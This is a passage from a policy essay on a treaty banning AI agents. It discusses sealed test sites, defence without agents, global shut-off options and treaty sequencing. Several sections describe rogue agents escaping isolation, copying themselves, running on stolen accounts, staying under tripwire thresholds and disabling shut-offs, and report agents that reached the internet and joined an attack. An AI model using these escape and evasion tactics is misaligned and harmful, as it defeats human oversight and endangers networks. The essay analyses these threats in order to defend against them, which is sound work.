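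Defenders could use test agents to check whether their monitoring tools detect an intruder and whether staff can shut down a network before the intruder spreads. They could also set up a hidden cluster, as in Project Bacchus, to see whether inspectors find it. Using the agents to hunt a real rogue agent would fall outside the exemption, just as defensive research does not entitle an army to use sarin on an invader.

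The treaty would have to limit copies, computing power and network access together. A limit on copies alone would be hard to check, but the number of chips at a site sets an upper bound on how many agents can run there. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose defenders wanted to rehearse against a group of that size using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The agents' records would take up 700 × 3.5 = 2,450 gigabytes, and the model about 700 more. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the site would need

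3,150 ÷ 80 ≈ 40 chips

This is a rough figure for one model, but it suggests that a useful test site could be small. The site would still have more than 16 chips, the threshold above which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty requires registration.

The strictest limit should be on network access. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated, so a test site should have no cable or radio link to the outside. Engineers could build a copy of a hospital's or power company's network inside the building for the agents to attack. Software would come in on discs that never leave, and only written reports would go out, after people had read them. A careless or dishonest employee could still carry an agent out on a USB stick, which is probably how the Stuxnet worm got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, where it damaged centrifuges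 around 2010.

Isolation would also keep the rule simple to enforce. If legal agents exist only inside a few sealed buildings, any agent on the open internet is illegal, whoever owns it.

Governments would have to hold the test agents themselves or closely supervise whoever did, because an exemption for any company that said it was testing would have covered OpenAI in July. Developers who wanted to test their models as agents would therefore have to bring them to the national site.

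An international inspectorate like the OPCW could check the sites. A visit every two years, as for smallpox, would be far too rare, because staff could start and delete thousands of agents between visits. Inspectors would need to stay on site permanently or leave cameras and power meters running. They would also need to count the chips and search everything that left the building. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections may expose company or state secrets, but a building used only for these tests would contain few of these. The main secret would be the results, since a list of successful attacks on a copied power network is also a guide to attacking the real one. The government could keep the results secret, as the 2002 code of conduct proposed for biodefence, while inspectors checked the equipment.

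Threat assessment would cause the hardest disputes. A government might say it had to train an agent to be unusually good at escaping and copying itself in order to learn how to stop such agents. That would be the AI equivalent of vaccine-resistant anthrax. The treaty could permit tests only with models already in public use and captured rogue agents. But defenders would then always be preparing for the previous attack, which matters more when models improve within months. As a compromise, the treaty could let a country train a more dangerous test agent only if the inspectorate agreed in advance that the test required it.

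### Equal allowances and a return to two tiers

Critics could say that such an exemption would recreate the two-tier regime. Every country would have the same right to test agents, but only those with enough chips and experts would make much use of it. Their engineers would keep their skills by practising with agents, while engineers elsewhere would lose theirs. The smallpox virus stocks also show that a temporary exception approved by the World Health Assembly can last for decades once powerful countries benefit from it.

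Supporters can reply that small, equal and inspected allowances would let a country do much less than a monopoly would. A country with the only legal agents could use them to spy on its neighbours or run its economy, but it could do neither with 40 chips in a sealed building. Any country could open a site on the same terms, and inspectors could close one that broke the rules. The CWC already works this way. It lets the United States and Luxembourg each keep a tonne of nerve agent for defence, and few governments complain that this is discriminatory.

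The reply succeeds on legal rights and everyday power. It is weaker on what happens if the treaty fails. The United States and China would have many thousands of chips running AI services nearby, and a team that knew how to turn those services into agents. A country with the same 40-chip allowance but no other data centres would have no other chips to run agents on.

Giving every country an equal exemption would also increase the risk of an accident, because there would be more sites. If 193 countries each had 40 chips, they could legally run about 135,000 agents between them. Suppose each site had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an agent escape, a made-up figure. With one site per country, the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be 1 − 0.999^1930, or about 85%. With 24 sites, roughly the number that countries have for chemicals, it would be 21%, and with five it would be 5%.

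Countries could reduce this risk by sharing a handful of sites run by an international body. Any member could book time, send observers and receive the defensive tools developed there. This would keep the number of sites low without giving any country special rights. But governments would hesitate to test copies of their own power grids where foreigners could watch, so the great powers would probably insist on national sites.

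### Why software is not like sarin

The chemical limits work because inspectors can weigh what a laboratory holds. If a laboratory makes ten kilograms of sarin and uses four, inspectors should find six in the store. If they find five, someone has to explain the missing kilogram. If someone stole it, they have only that kilogram and would need a chemical plant to make more.

Ten agents can be copied into many more. Counting them does not reveal a theft, because the thief takes only a copy and can then make as many more as the available chips can run. If each copy could make another every ten minutes, one agent would become more than a thousand in 100 minutes. It is equally hard to prove that an agent has been destroyed. Inspectors can watch a furnace burn the last sarin rocket, but they cannot learn whether another copy of an agent exists by watching a technician delete a file.

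A limit on test agents would therefore apply to the test site and its chips rather than to the agents themselves. It could restrict how many agents run there and make an escape less likely, but it could not limit the damage an agent did after escaping.

Smallpox is a closer comparison, because a single vial could start an epidemic. WHO therefore restricts where the virus may be kept and who may work with it more than the quantity held. Its 20% rule also limits how much of the virus's genetic material a laboratory may hold. A treaty on agents might similarly bar anyone outside the test sites from holding a complete attack agent, meaning the model together with its hacking tools and the records of earlier attacks.

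Such a rule would be weaker for agents, because a programmer would need only the stolen tools to turn a legal AI service into an attack agent. Making the smallpox virus from its public genome still takes a laboratory and considerable skill.

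## Defending against rogue agents without running agents

A sealed test site would help a country prepare for rogue agents, but under a universal ban nobody could send agents out to fight them. People would have to use AI services and ordinary software to prevent agents from going rogue, harden computers against attack, detect and contain intruders, and repair the damage. Giving up agents would weaken hardening and containment the most, because agents already do much of the hardening and people may be too slow to contain intruders.

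### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed argument that a world with strong AI services could defend itself. He wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, before today's chatbots existed. He argues that companies could build advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, instead of a single agent with broad goals. Some of these services would develop new services. People could then have superhuman help with almost any task before anybody built a superintelligent agent.

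A rogue agent would face opponents who had already used equally capable AI to prepare. Drexler points out that a talent for hacking gives an agent overwhelming power only if nobody else has a similar talent. He suggests that AI services first compete in simulations, with one side designing attacks and the other designing defences. The simulations would favour the attackers, but the defenders would have far more computing power and equipment. Governments would then install the defences that had won by a wide margin, watch for anyone acquiring dangerous physical capabilities, and keep enough force ready to stop them.

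Drexler also addresses the worry that people decide too slowly, arguing that leaders have time to choose a strategy and that the strategy can include instant responses. American nuclear plans, for example, took decades to develop but provide for a rapid counterstrike. Only "tactical" decisions, such as when to fire a defensive missile, need a machine's speed.

A broad ban on agents would outlaw part of this plan. Drexler counts "stable, task-focused agents" among his services, and a security system that countered an intruder for an hour without human approval would be an agent. His argument supports a narrow ban on agents with open-ended goals better than it supports a ban on every system that acts without approval.

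Development has also not followed the order Drexler hoped for. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of his own report, he judged that its model "fits today's reality quite well". But companies have since sold agents to tens of millions of people, and no government has built the defences he described. A ban could restore that order by holding agents back while services improve. However, a service capable enough to design those defences would also make a formidable agent if somebody ran it in a loop.

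### Prevention with a predictor that does not act

Most prevention would come from the ban and ordinary security. AI companies could guard their models against theft, cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of chips, and AI services could flag customers whose requests look like an agent's. Defensive agents would add little except the ability to investigate more suspicious customers at once.

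*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious service called Scientist AI. Its lead designer is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI. One part would generate theories to explain observed data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The system would answer questions without pursuing goals, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next.

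Scientist AI could act as a guard by checking an action another AI system proposes. It would consider the plausible meanings of a safety rule and estimate the chance that the action breaks the rule under at least one of them. If the chance were too high, it would block the action.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the guard a more exact test, which compares the odds of harm with and without the action. Suppose a hospital has a 0.1% chance of a serious computer failure tomorrow, and a new software patch would raise it to 1%. The increase in the logarithm of the odds is

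ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 2.3

A guard with a threshold of 2 would refuse the patch. *AI Safety* (2026) uses a similar example, in which agent software proposes a patch and the predictor estimates its benefits and harms before it is applied.

A universal ban would remove most of the agents that Scientist AI is supposed to act as a guardrail for. Defenders could still use Scientist AI to check plans from people or less trustworthy services. Many current models learn by imitating people and earning their approval, so they may slant their answers to please people. Scientist AI would learn from records of the form "somebody claimed this" instead of treating each claim as a fact, and its training would never reward it for what happened after it answered.

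Bengio and colleagues prove that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor, but only under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. The proof does not cover ordinary prediction errors or people who misuse the predictor. The design also needs a method for separating claims from facts. The 2026 paper sets requirements for that method but does not supply a finished algorithm.

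Scientist AI would also be easy to convert into an agent. The 2025 paper explains that anyone could do this by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. It also accepts that treaties cannot remove the danger completely and that a safe superintelligent agent "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system". This is a significant concession from the leading advocates of non-agentic AI, but it concerns superintelligence and does not imply that defenders need agents against the kinds of agents now on sale.

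### Hardening software with proofs

A rogue agent usually needs a software flaw to break in. Programmers find many flaws by testing, but tests cannot show that none are left. In formal verification, programmers write a mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in certain ways, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Writing these proofs used to be slow. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel that Drexler cites as an example of provable security, took about 20 person-years.

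AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and a partner, Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

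The proofs have a limited scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 points at which test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that the program will not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a simplified model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design that few servers use. The proofs would not stop an intruder with a stolen password, because it would not need to crash anything.

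Claude almost certainly worked as an agent for much of this project, since nobody could have supervised 180 million lines step by step. Anthropic also had Claude write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

A ban would not necessarily end this work. Suppose a service wrote 500 lines at a time and a person spent ten seconds approving each batch. The 180 million lines would need 360,000 approvals, which would take 1,000 hours. If nine attempts in ten failed, the total would be 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. That is a lot of work, but much less than 20 person-years for a single kernel.

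People who click "approve" every ten seconds are not really supervising, though. A treaty could more sensibly exempt proof-writing systems whose only tool is a proof checker and whose computers have no network connection. People could trust the proofs without having to trust the AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again. People would still have to read the statement each proof establishes, because a valid proof of the wrong property would not provide any protection.

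*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a blog post from Galois, a company that works on formal verification, suggests that cheap proofs that code is correct could end the race to patch each new flaw. That would favour a ban, because defenders could do the slow work in advance and would not need agents during an attack. But the 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software, and programmers would need new proofs whenever they changed the code.

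### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing is an example of defenders searching for flaws without proving that none remain. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners scanned their own code first and had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Glasswing is a small two-tier regime run by a company, because Anthropic decides who gets the model.

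Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. By early November the record listed 37,966 findings, of which programmers had marked only 217, or 0.6%, as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security vulnerabilities.

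The count from VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, misses much of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The overall repair rate could therefore be much higher. The backlog in open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, is still a serious problem because a rogue agent might need only one unfixed flaw.

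At least some of the searching for flaws used agents. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour Mythos run in which a system from the security company Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one project, most of which would let an attacker run code without logging in. An AI service could read the same files and point out suspicious lines, but a person would have to test each one.

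In the short term, a ban on such agents might do little harm to open-source projects that already receive more reports than they can handle. Losing agents that write and test repairs would do more harm. Claude repaired some of the bugs it found during the proof project, and agents could reduce the backlog if they were widely used for this. Services could also draft repairs, but maintainers would have to run the tests and send the errors back themselves.

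### Detecting an intruder

People and AI services could do much of the detection. A program can send each hour's network records to a service, which marks anything unusual for a person to examine. Defenders can also plant fake passwords on their servers and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses one. An agent could do more by following an intruder from machine to machine and deciding where to look next.

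Defenders may take longer to identify an intruder than to detect it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The report identifies attribution as a key need because it affects how other countries should respond. A president who wrongly blamed China might retaliate against it while the agents continued to spread.

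The exercise's designers chose the week-long delay in attribution, so the delay is not evidence of how long attribution takes. But OpenAI did take about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A ban would let a company shut down an unknown agent before anyone identified its owner, so slow attribution would delay the diplomatic response more than it would delay containing the agent.

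### The speed problem

A rogue agent that copies itself may spread while people are deciding what to do. If the number of copies doubles every d hours and people need L hours to approve a response, the number grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table gives an illustration with invented doubling times.

| Copies double every | Growth in 1 hour | Growth in 24 hours | Growth in 72 hours |
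|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.03 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 12 hours | 1.06 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 6 hours | 1.12 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

If a government takes three days to decide on a response, a single rogue agent will have become 8 copies if it doubles once a day, or 4,096 if it doubles four times a day. If an officer on duty can decide within an hour, the difference between those rates hardly matters. Defenders might therefore gain more from a phone line that is always staffed than from agents of their own, provided that copies take hours to double.

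Nobody knows how fast a rogue agent would spread. The Slammer worm, an ordinary piece of malware, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first in 2003 and infected most of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. But Slammer was only 376 bytes long, whereas the weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up almost 700 gigabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 93 minutes.

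A copy also needs chips to run on. If each H100 can run 10 to 90 agents, as estimated from the DeepSeek figures, 4,096 copies would need about 45 to 410 of these chips. The agents would have to find that many poorly guarded chips, and their growth would slow as such chips ran out. Keeping track of chips would therefore help with containment as well as inspection. Smaller models would spread more easily, because some can run on a single chip.

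An agent could avoid both limits by copying only its harness, which is tiny, and sending requests to a commercial AI service through stolen accounts. It could then copy itself faster, but it would also be easier to stop, because the company could close the accounts and cut off every copy that used them.

To contain a rogue agent, defenders must remove copies faster than the survivors multiply. If the copies double every six hours, defenders have to remove more than half of them every six hours to make the number fall. People would need a single action that worked against many copies, such as revoking a stolen password everywhere or fixing a flaw that all the copies used, because they could not approve each removal separately fast enough.

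### Shut-offs that people approve in advance

Defenders can save time by deciding how to respond before an attack. A hospital could program its network equipment to disconnect a laboratory if one of the laboratory's computers suddenly tried to contact a thousand others. The equipment could act in less than a second, and the hospital's managers would have approved the response months earlier.

American stock exchanges already do something similar. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, the exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes, usually without asking whether the fall is justified. They halted trading four times in March 2020. The rule gives people time to think, which a hospital would also need.

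Such a shut-off is not an agent if it carries out one fixed action when it detects a fixed condition, because it does not pursue a goal over many steps or choose its next move. A more flexible system that could isolate one server, trace the intruder, isolate another server and change a password would be an agent, even if its owner called it a firewall.

The simple version is easier to allow but also easier to fool. An intruder that knew the rule could avoid the shut-off by contacting 900 computers instead of a thousand. It could also trigger the shut-off deliberately, which might cause the harm it intended, for example by making a hospital disconnect its own laboratory. False alarms would be disruptive too. If 10,000 organisations each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, about ten would disconnect themselves needlessly every day.

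Defenders could reduce these problems by making the first response mild. Equipment might slow a connection for ten minutes while it called a person, and cut the connection only if nobody answered. Defenders could also keep the shut-off on a separate device that the main network cannot reprogram, because an agent that had taken over the network might otherwise disable it. These measures would help against a fairly crude agent, but a very capable one might learn the rules and stay within them until it was ready to attack.

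### Global measures of last resort

If a rogue agent had already spread around the world, local shut-offs might come too late. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could then do alone and at short notice. It considers an extreme case in which the AI threatens the government's survival or human life on a large scale. None of the options it examines looks reliable.

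One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power lines. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres often have substantial walls. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and fire back.

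A second option is to shut down the internet. The United States might do this by interfering with the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the system's central servers, and nine of them are headquartered there. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A rogue AI could also store the addresses and do without the names.

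Vermeer considers two other ways to disrupt the internet. The large network companies that carry most traffic could stop announcing routes to one another, but many of them are outside American control. Governments could also physically disconnect undersea cables and exchanges, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and over a thousand exchanges, but disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic.

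None of these shutdowns would remove the AI from computers it already occupied. People would have to do that separately and coordinate the work without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He classes both as tools because their designers would limit their independence. Yet both would have to break into computers and adapt to an opponent without waiting for instructions, so a universal ban would almost certainly cover them.

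This is awkward for supporters of a ban, because Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options. He also warns that an AI hunter free enough to beat a rogue AI might escape human control, while one kept under control might lose. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

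The paper also gives a ban some support. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and measures that need agreement with other countries. He concludes that countries that had planned together could respond quickly in many places and do less damage than any of the global measures would. A treaty would be a natural way to organise this, because members could agree in advance who would disconnect which exchange and who could give the order. However, a two-tier treaty could include the same plan and add a hunter as a reserve.

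### Recovery

After containing a rogue agent, people would have to clean infected computers, restore data and make sure no copy had survived. They have done similar work without agents. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya destroyed much of the computer network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Its staff reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. They recovered essential records from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected a server before the malware reached it.

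Maersk was lucky, but anyone can keep a copy of important data on a disconnected machine. AI services could help engineers by identifying damaged files and writing repair instructions. Agents could carry out those repairs on thousands of machines at once, saving days or weeks, which could matter a great deal if hospitals or power stations were down.

A rogue agent might hide a copy of itself and return later, which NotPetya did not try to do after Maersk removed it. If one copy survived and doubled every six hours, there could be thousands again three days later. Engineers would therefore need to repair the flaw that let the agent in before reconnecting anything, and the slow pace of repairs in Glasswing suggests this could be the hardest part.

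Some researchers favour preparing for recovery whatever happens to AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to restrict its progress. Their strategy does not require agreement among rivals, which is an important advantage over a ban. But resilience helps only if enough people and equipment survive to rebuild.

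### How much depends on defence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds that defence could not keep up with a superintelligent agent, so people must rely on prevention. An attacker much cleverer than its opponents could find flaws they had never imagined or persuade an employee to let it in. Without endorsing a ban, Vermeer similarly argues that if people have no good response to a global catastrophe, they must make sure it never happens.

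Drexler would reply that the attacker need not be cleverer than its opponents, because defenders could have superintelligent services. The institute's draft treaty would rule out such services along with the agents, since its limits apply to training, so the two positions are hard to combine. The stronger the services are, the more they help defenders prepare, but the more dangerous any illegal agent becomes, because a cheat has a better model to put in a loop.

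Good defences would have benefits that a ban lacks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they would also protect against an obedient superintelligence in the hands of a rogue state or an ambitious company. They could also make it safe to publish powerful models. The post calls such defences difficult to build, and the unfixed flaws in ordinary software are good reason to agree.

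The best evidence that defenders need agents is that agents already find flaws and write proofs on a scale that people could not match by hand. But this shows that agents are useful before an attack, when defenders could often replace them with services and more time. There is much less evidence about fighting a rogue agent with another agent, because Vermeer's hunter does not exist.

A ban would also leave fewer agents that could go rogue. If Amodei is right that a swarm could soon take over the internet, the number of agents running and the number of chips they can reach matter a great deal. But most of the reduction would come from taking agents away from the public, which a two-tier regime would also do.

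The following example compares the possibilities, again using invented numbers. It assumes that illegal agents go rogue more often than agents in ordinary legal use, because their owners take fewer precautions. It also assumes that enforcers' agents go rogue as often as illegal ones, because their work is riskier, and are the hardest to stop.

| | No restrictions | Two-tier regime | Universal ban |
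|---|---|---|---|
| Legal agents | 100 million | 10,000 | None |
| Illegal agents | None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Agents that go rogue each year | 100 | 10 illegal, 1 enforcer's | 10 illegal |
| Share that defenders stop in time | 99% | 99% of illegal, 50% of enforcers' | 80% |
| Serious attacks each year | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |

On these numbers the universal ban does worst, because defenders without agents miss too many of the remaining rogue agents. The ban would match having no restrictions if defenders stopped 90% of them, and it would match the two-tier regime at 94%. Even if defenders stopped only 80%, the ban would beat the two-tier regime if five of the enforcers' agents went rogue each year instead of one. The two-tier regime would then have 0.1 serious attacks from illegal agents and 2.5 from the enforcers' own.

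Better hardening would strengthen the case for a universal ban more than the case for a two-tier regime, because defenders without agents gain the most when attacks fail at the start. Governments could therefore use agents now, before a ban takes effect, to prove software safe and repair known flaws. The proofs and repairs would remain after the agents were gone, although somebody would have to keep them up to date.

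## Reaching zero and dealing with a state that cheats

A universal ban would begin with the United States and China both running agents and neither trusting the other to stop. The treaty would have to settle who gives up what first, and then give both countries a reason to keep complying. The atomic talks of 1946 failed over the same problems.

### Who disarms first

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium supplies. The United States would keep its bombs while the Authority set up its controls in stages. Baruch gave no date for disarmament, but said that once the controls worked and governments had agreed on punishments for violations,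 the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. According to a cable that the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening, countries would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months of signing. A committee would work out methods of policing and punishment later. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in favour of Baruch's approach.

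Each plan put the larger risk on the other side. According to OSTI's government history *international control*, the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs and could keep finding fault with the controls. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the American plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts.

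In November Stalin agreed to permanent inspectors, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Baruch had insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing his proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

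The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a fairer sequence. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Both governments wanted bombs, and the dispute over sequence gave them a respectable reason not to agree.

The United States and China could have a similar argument about agents. If they followed Baruch's order, both would keep their agents until inspectors had registered the chips and could check the data centres. The tools for this may take years to develop, and meanwhile everyone else might have to do without agents. That would in effect be a two-tier regime, and it could become permanent if the two countries decided when the controls were good enough. A treaty could reduce this risk by setting a deadline and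 letting other members judge the controls.

If both governments followed Gromyko's sequence, they would delete their agents within three months, before anyone could check. But deleting agents is much easier to reverse than dismantling bombs. In 1946 the United States would have needed months or years to replace a dismantled arsenal, while a government that deletes its agents can start new ones the next day. It therefore risks little by going first, and its rival learns little from seeing it do so.

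Chips would be harder to agree on. A country that registers its chips, lets foreigners monitor them and connects them with slow cables cannot quickly regain what it gives up. The two countries could do this in equal stages, as the Chemical Weapons Convention required for nerve gas, with each placing a fifth of its chips under monitoring at a time. They would first have to agree on how many chips each had, and a country that hid some at the start would gain at every later stage.

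### An international body with the only agents

Baruch's Authority could also be a model for a middle course between a two-tier regime and no agents at all. An international body could hold a monopoly on legal agents and use them to hunt rogue ones, while no state had agents of its own.

Baruch wanted the Authority alone to research atomic explosives, because he thought it could recognise misuse only if it knew more than anyone else. He also argued that inspection would be easier if only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, since any such plant in other hands would be an "unambiguous danger signal". An AI agent running outside the body's own computers would be an equally clear sign of cheating, provided that inspectors could recognise it as an agent.

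The Authority's plants would have had to be on some country's territory. Baruch wanted to spread them around the world, and admitted that a government that seized one might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A government that seized the international body's computers could run the body's agents the same day. It might not need to seize them if it could bribe an employee to copy the software.

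Governments would also fight over who directed the body. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could block any action against itself. Without vetoes, they would be creating a body that might break into their own networks against their wishes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, raises a related worry that a single global project to develop AI could become powerful compared with any one member and would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation.

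*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, because the bomb had created a sense of crisis. A disaster caused by AI agents might create a similar one. But the review also finds that most researchers treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning.

### Schelling and Schell on a world at zero

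Even if every country gave up its nuclear weapons, they would still know how to make them. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought this would make a world without nuclear weapons dangerous. In the central passage of his essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he predicts that the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen others would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans to rebuild nuclear weapons". They would hold drills and choose targets in one another's nuclear facilities. The first country to rebuild could coerce the rest, so in a crisis each would fear that a rival had already begun, and would want to rebuild first or bomb the rival's factories.

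*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009), a reply to Schelling, traces this argument to a belief in the "seemingly limitless power" of nuclear weapons. A country would be foolish not to race if its first three bombs could win a crisis, but racing would look much less attractive if those bombs would mostly provoke everyone else into building more.

The writer Jonathan Schell had already used the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons as an argument for abolishing them. According to Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*, his 1984 book *The Abolition* answered readers who complained that *The Fate of the Earth*, published two years earlier, offered no route to disarmament. Schell started from the idea that disarmament delays the start of any nuclear war, a review in Peace Calendar explains. If armies took the warheads off their missiles, they would have to put them back before a war could start,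 and if they dismantled the warheads too, they would have to build new ones.

Schell argued that deterrence would continue during that time. A country that broke the agreement would know that its rivals could rebuild too, leaving it only a short lead before the old danger returned. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that abolition would rest on "each nation's knowledge" that a breakdown would benefit nobody, and would need no world police force. The reviewer thought he had left the hard political questions unanswered.

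Schelling and Schell agree that countries could rebuild, but disagree about how much a country could do with a head start. Suppose one country needs 60 days to build a bomb and its rival needs 90. The faster country has a monopoly for 30 days, which is long enough to issue threats or bomb the rival's factories. If they need six hours and nine hours to restart their agents, the monopoly lasts only three hours.

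### How fast agents could return

How long it takes to restart agents depends on what the ban leaves behind. The middle row below assumes a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's on 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed.

| What a country still has | Time until it has agents |
|---|---|
| Trained models and chips that run AI services | Hours |
| 10,000 chips but no trained models | About 12 days of training |
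| No AI chips and no factories that make them | Possibly a decade or more |

The estimate in the last row comes from Scher and colleagues, who decided against destroying the world's AI chips because they wanted people to keep the benefits of AI services and thought inspectors could track the chips instead. The middle row leaves out failed attempts and the work of gathering data, so 12 days is an underestimate. Because so many capable models are already public, a country under a ban on agents would usually be in the top row anyway.

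This helps Schell's argument in one respect. If both the United States and China could restart their agents within hours, neither could expect an open breakout to give it a long lead, unless it used those hours to attack and shut down the other side's data centres. Nobody knows whether agents could do that, so cautious governments would keep some chips in several protected places.

But the argument works only for countries with plenty of chips. Luxembourg could not deter China by threatening to restart its agents, because it would not have the computers to run them. The argument also depends on rivals noticing the breakout. A government that secretly ran 500 agents would not set off a race, because its rivals would not know about them.

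Schelling's fears about a crisis apply especially to agents. Each government would keep a team ready to restart them and might do so on a rumour, since it could switch them off afterwards. No diplomat could arrange an inspection in six hours. Governments would then start many agents in a hurry, with few of a careful developer's precautions, and some might escape. Unlike ten bombs built in a nuclear crisis and kept locked up, ten thousand agents started in a panic could do damage without anyone ordering them to.

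Making agents slower to restart would help. Countries could store their most capable models in sealed vaults that need keys from several governments to open, and keep only weaker models in daily use. Restarting the best agents might then take days instead of hours, though this would not affect agents that run on published models.

### What a cheat stands to gain

The simple model below shows how likely detection must be to keep a state honest. It is an illustration, and all the values in it are invented. A state gains A if it runs illegal agents and nobody finds out. If others catch it, it loses S and keeps nothing. When the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

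(1 − p) × A − p × S

The state does better by complying if this is negative, which happens when

p > A ÷ (A + S)

| Gain if unseen (A) | Loss if caught (S) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 | 160 | 20% |

A universal ban may increase A. Under a two-tier regime, a country that hid a few hundred agents would still face enforcers with thousands, so the hidden agents might be worth only 5. Under a universal ban, the cheat would be the only country with agents, and they might be worth 40. With S at 10, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 33% to 80%.

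A ban may also make detection easier, since a cheat could not hide its agents among legal ones. Suppose this raised the chance of detection from 40% to 70%. The country would still cheat under the ban, because deterring it would take an 80% chance of detection, whereas it would have complied under the two-tier regime, where 33% was enough. The ban would need even better detection or heavier punishment. With A at 40 and detection at 70%, S would have to exceed about 17.

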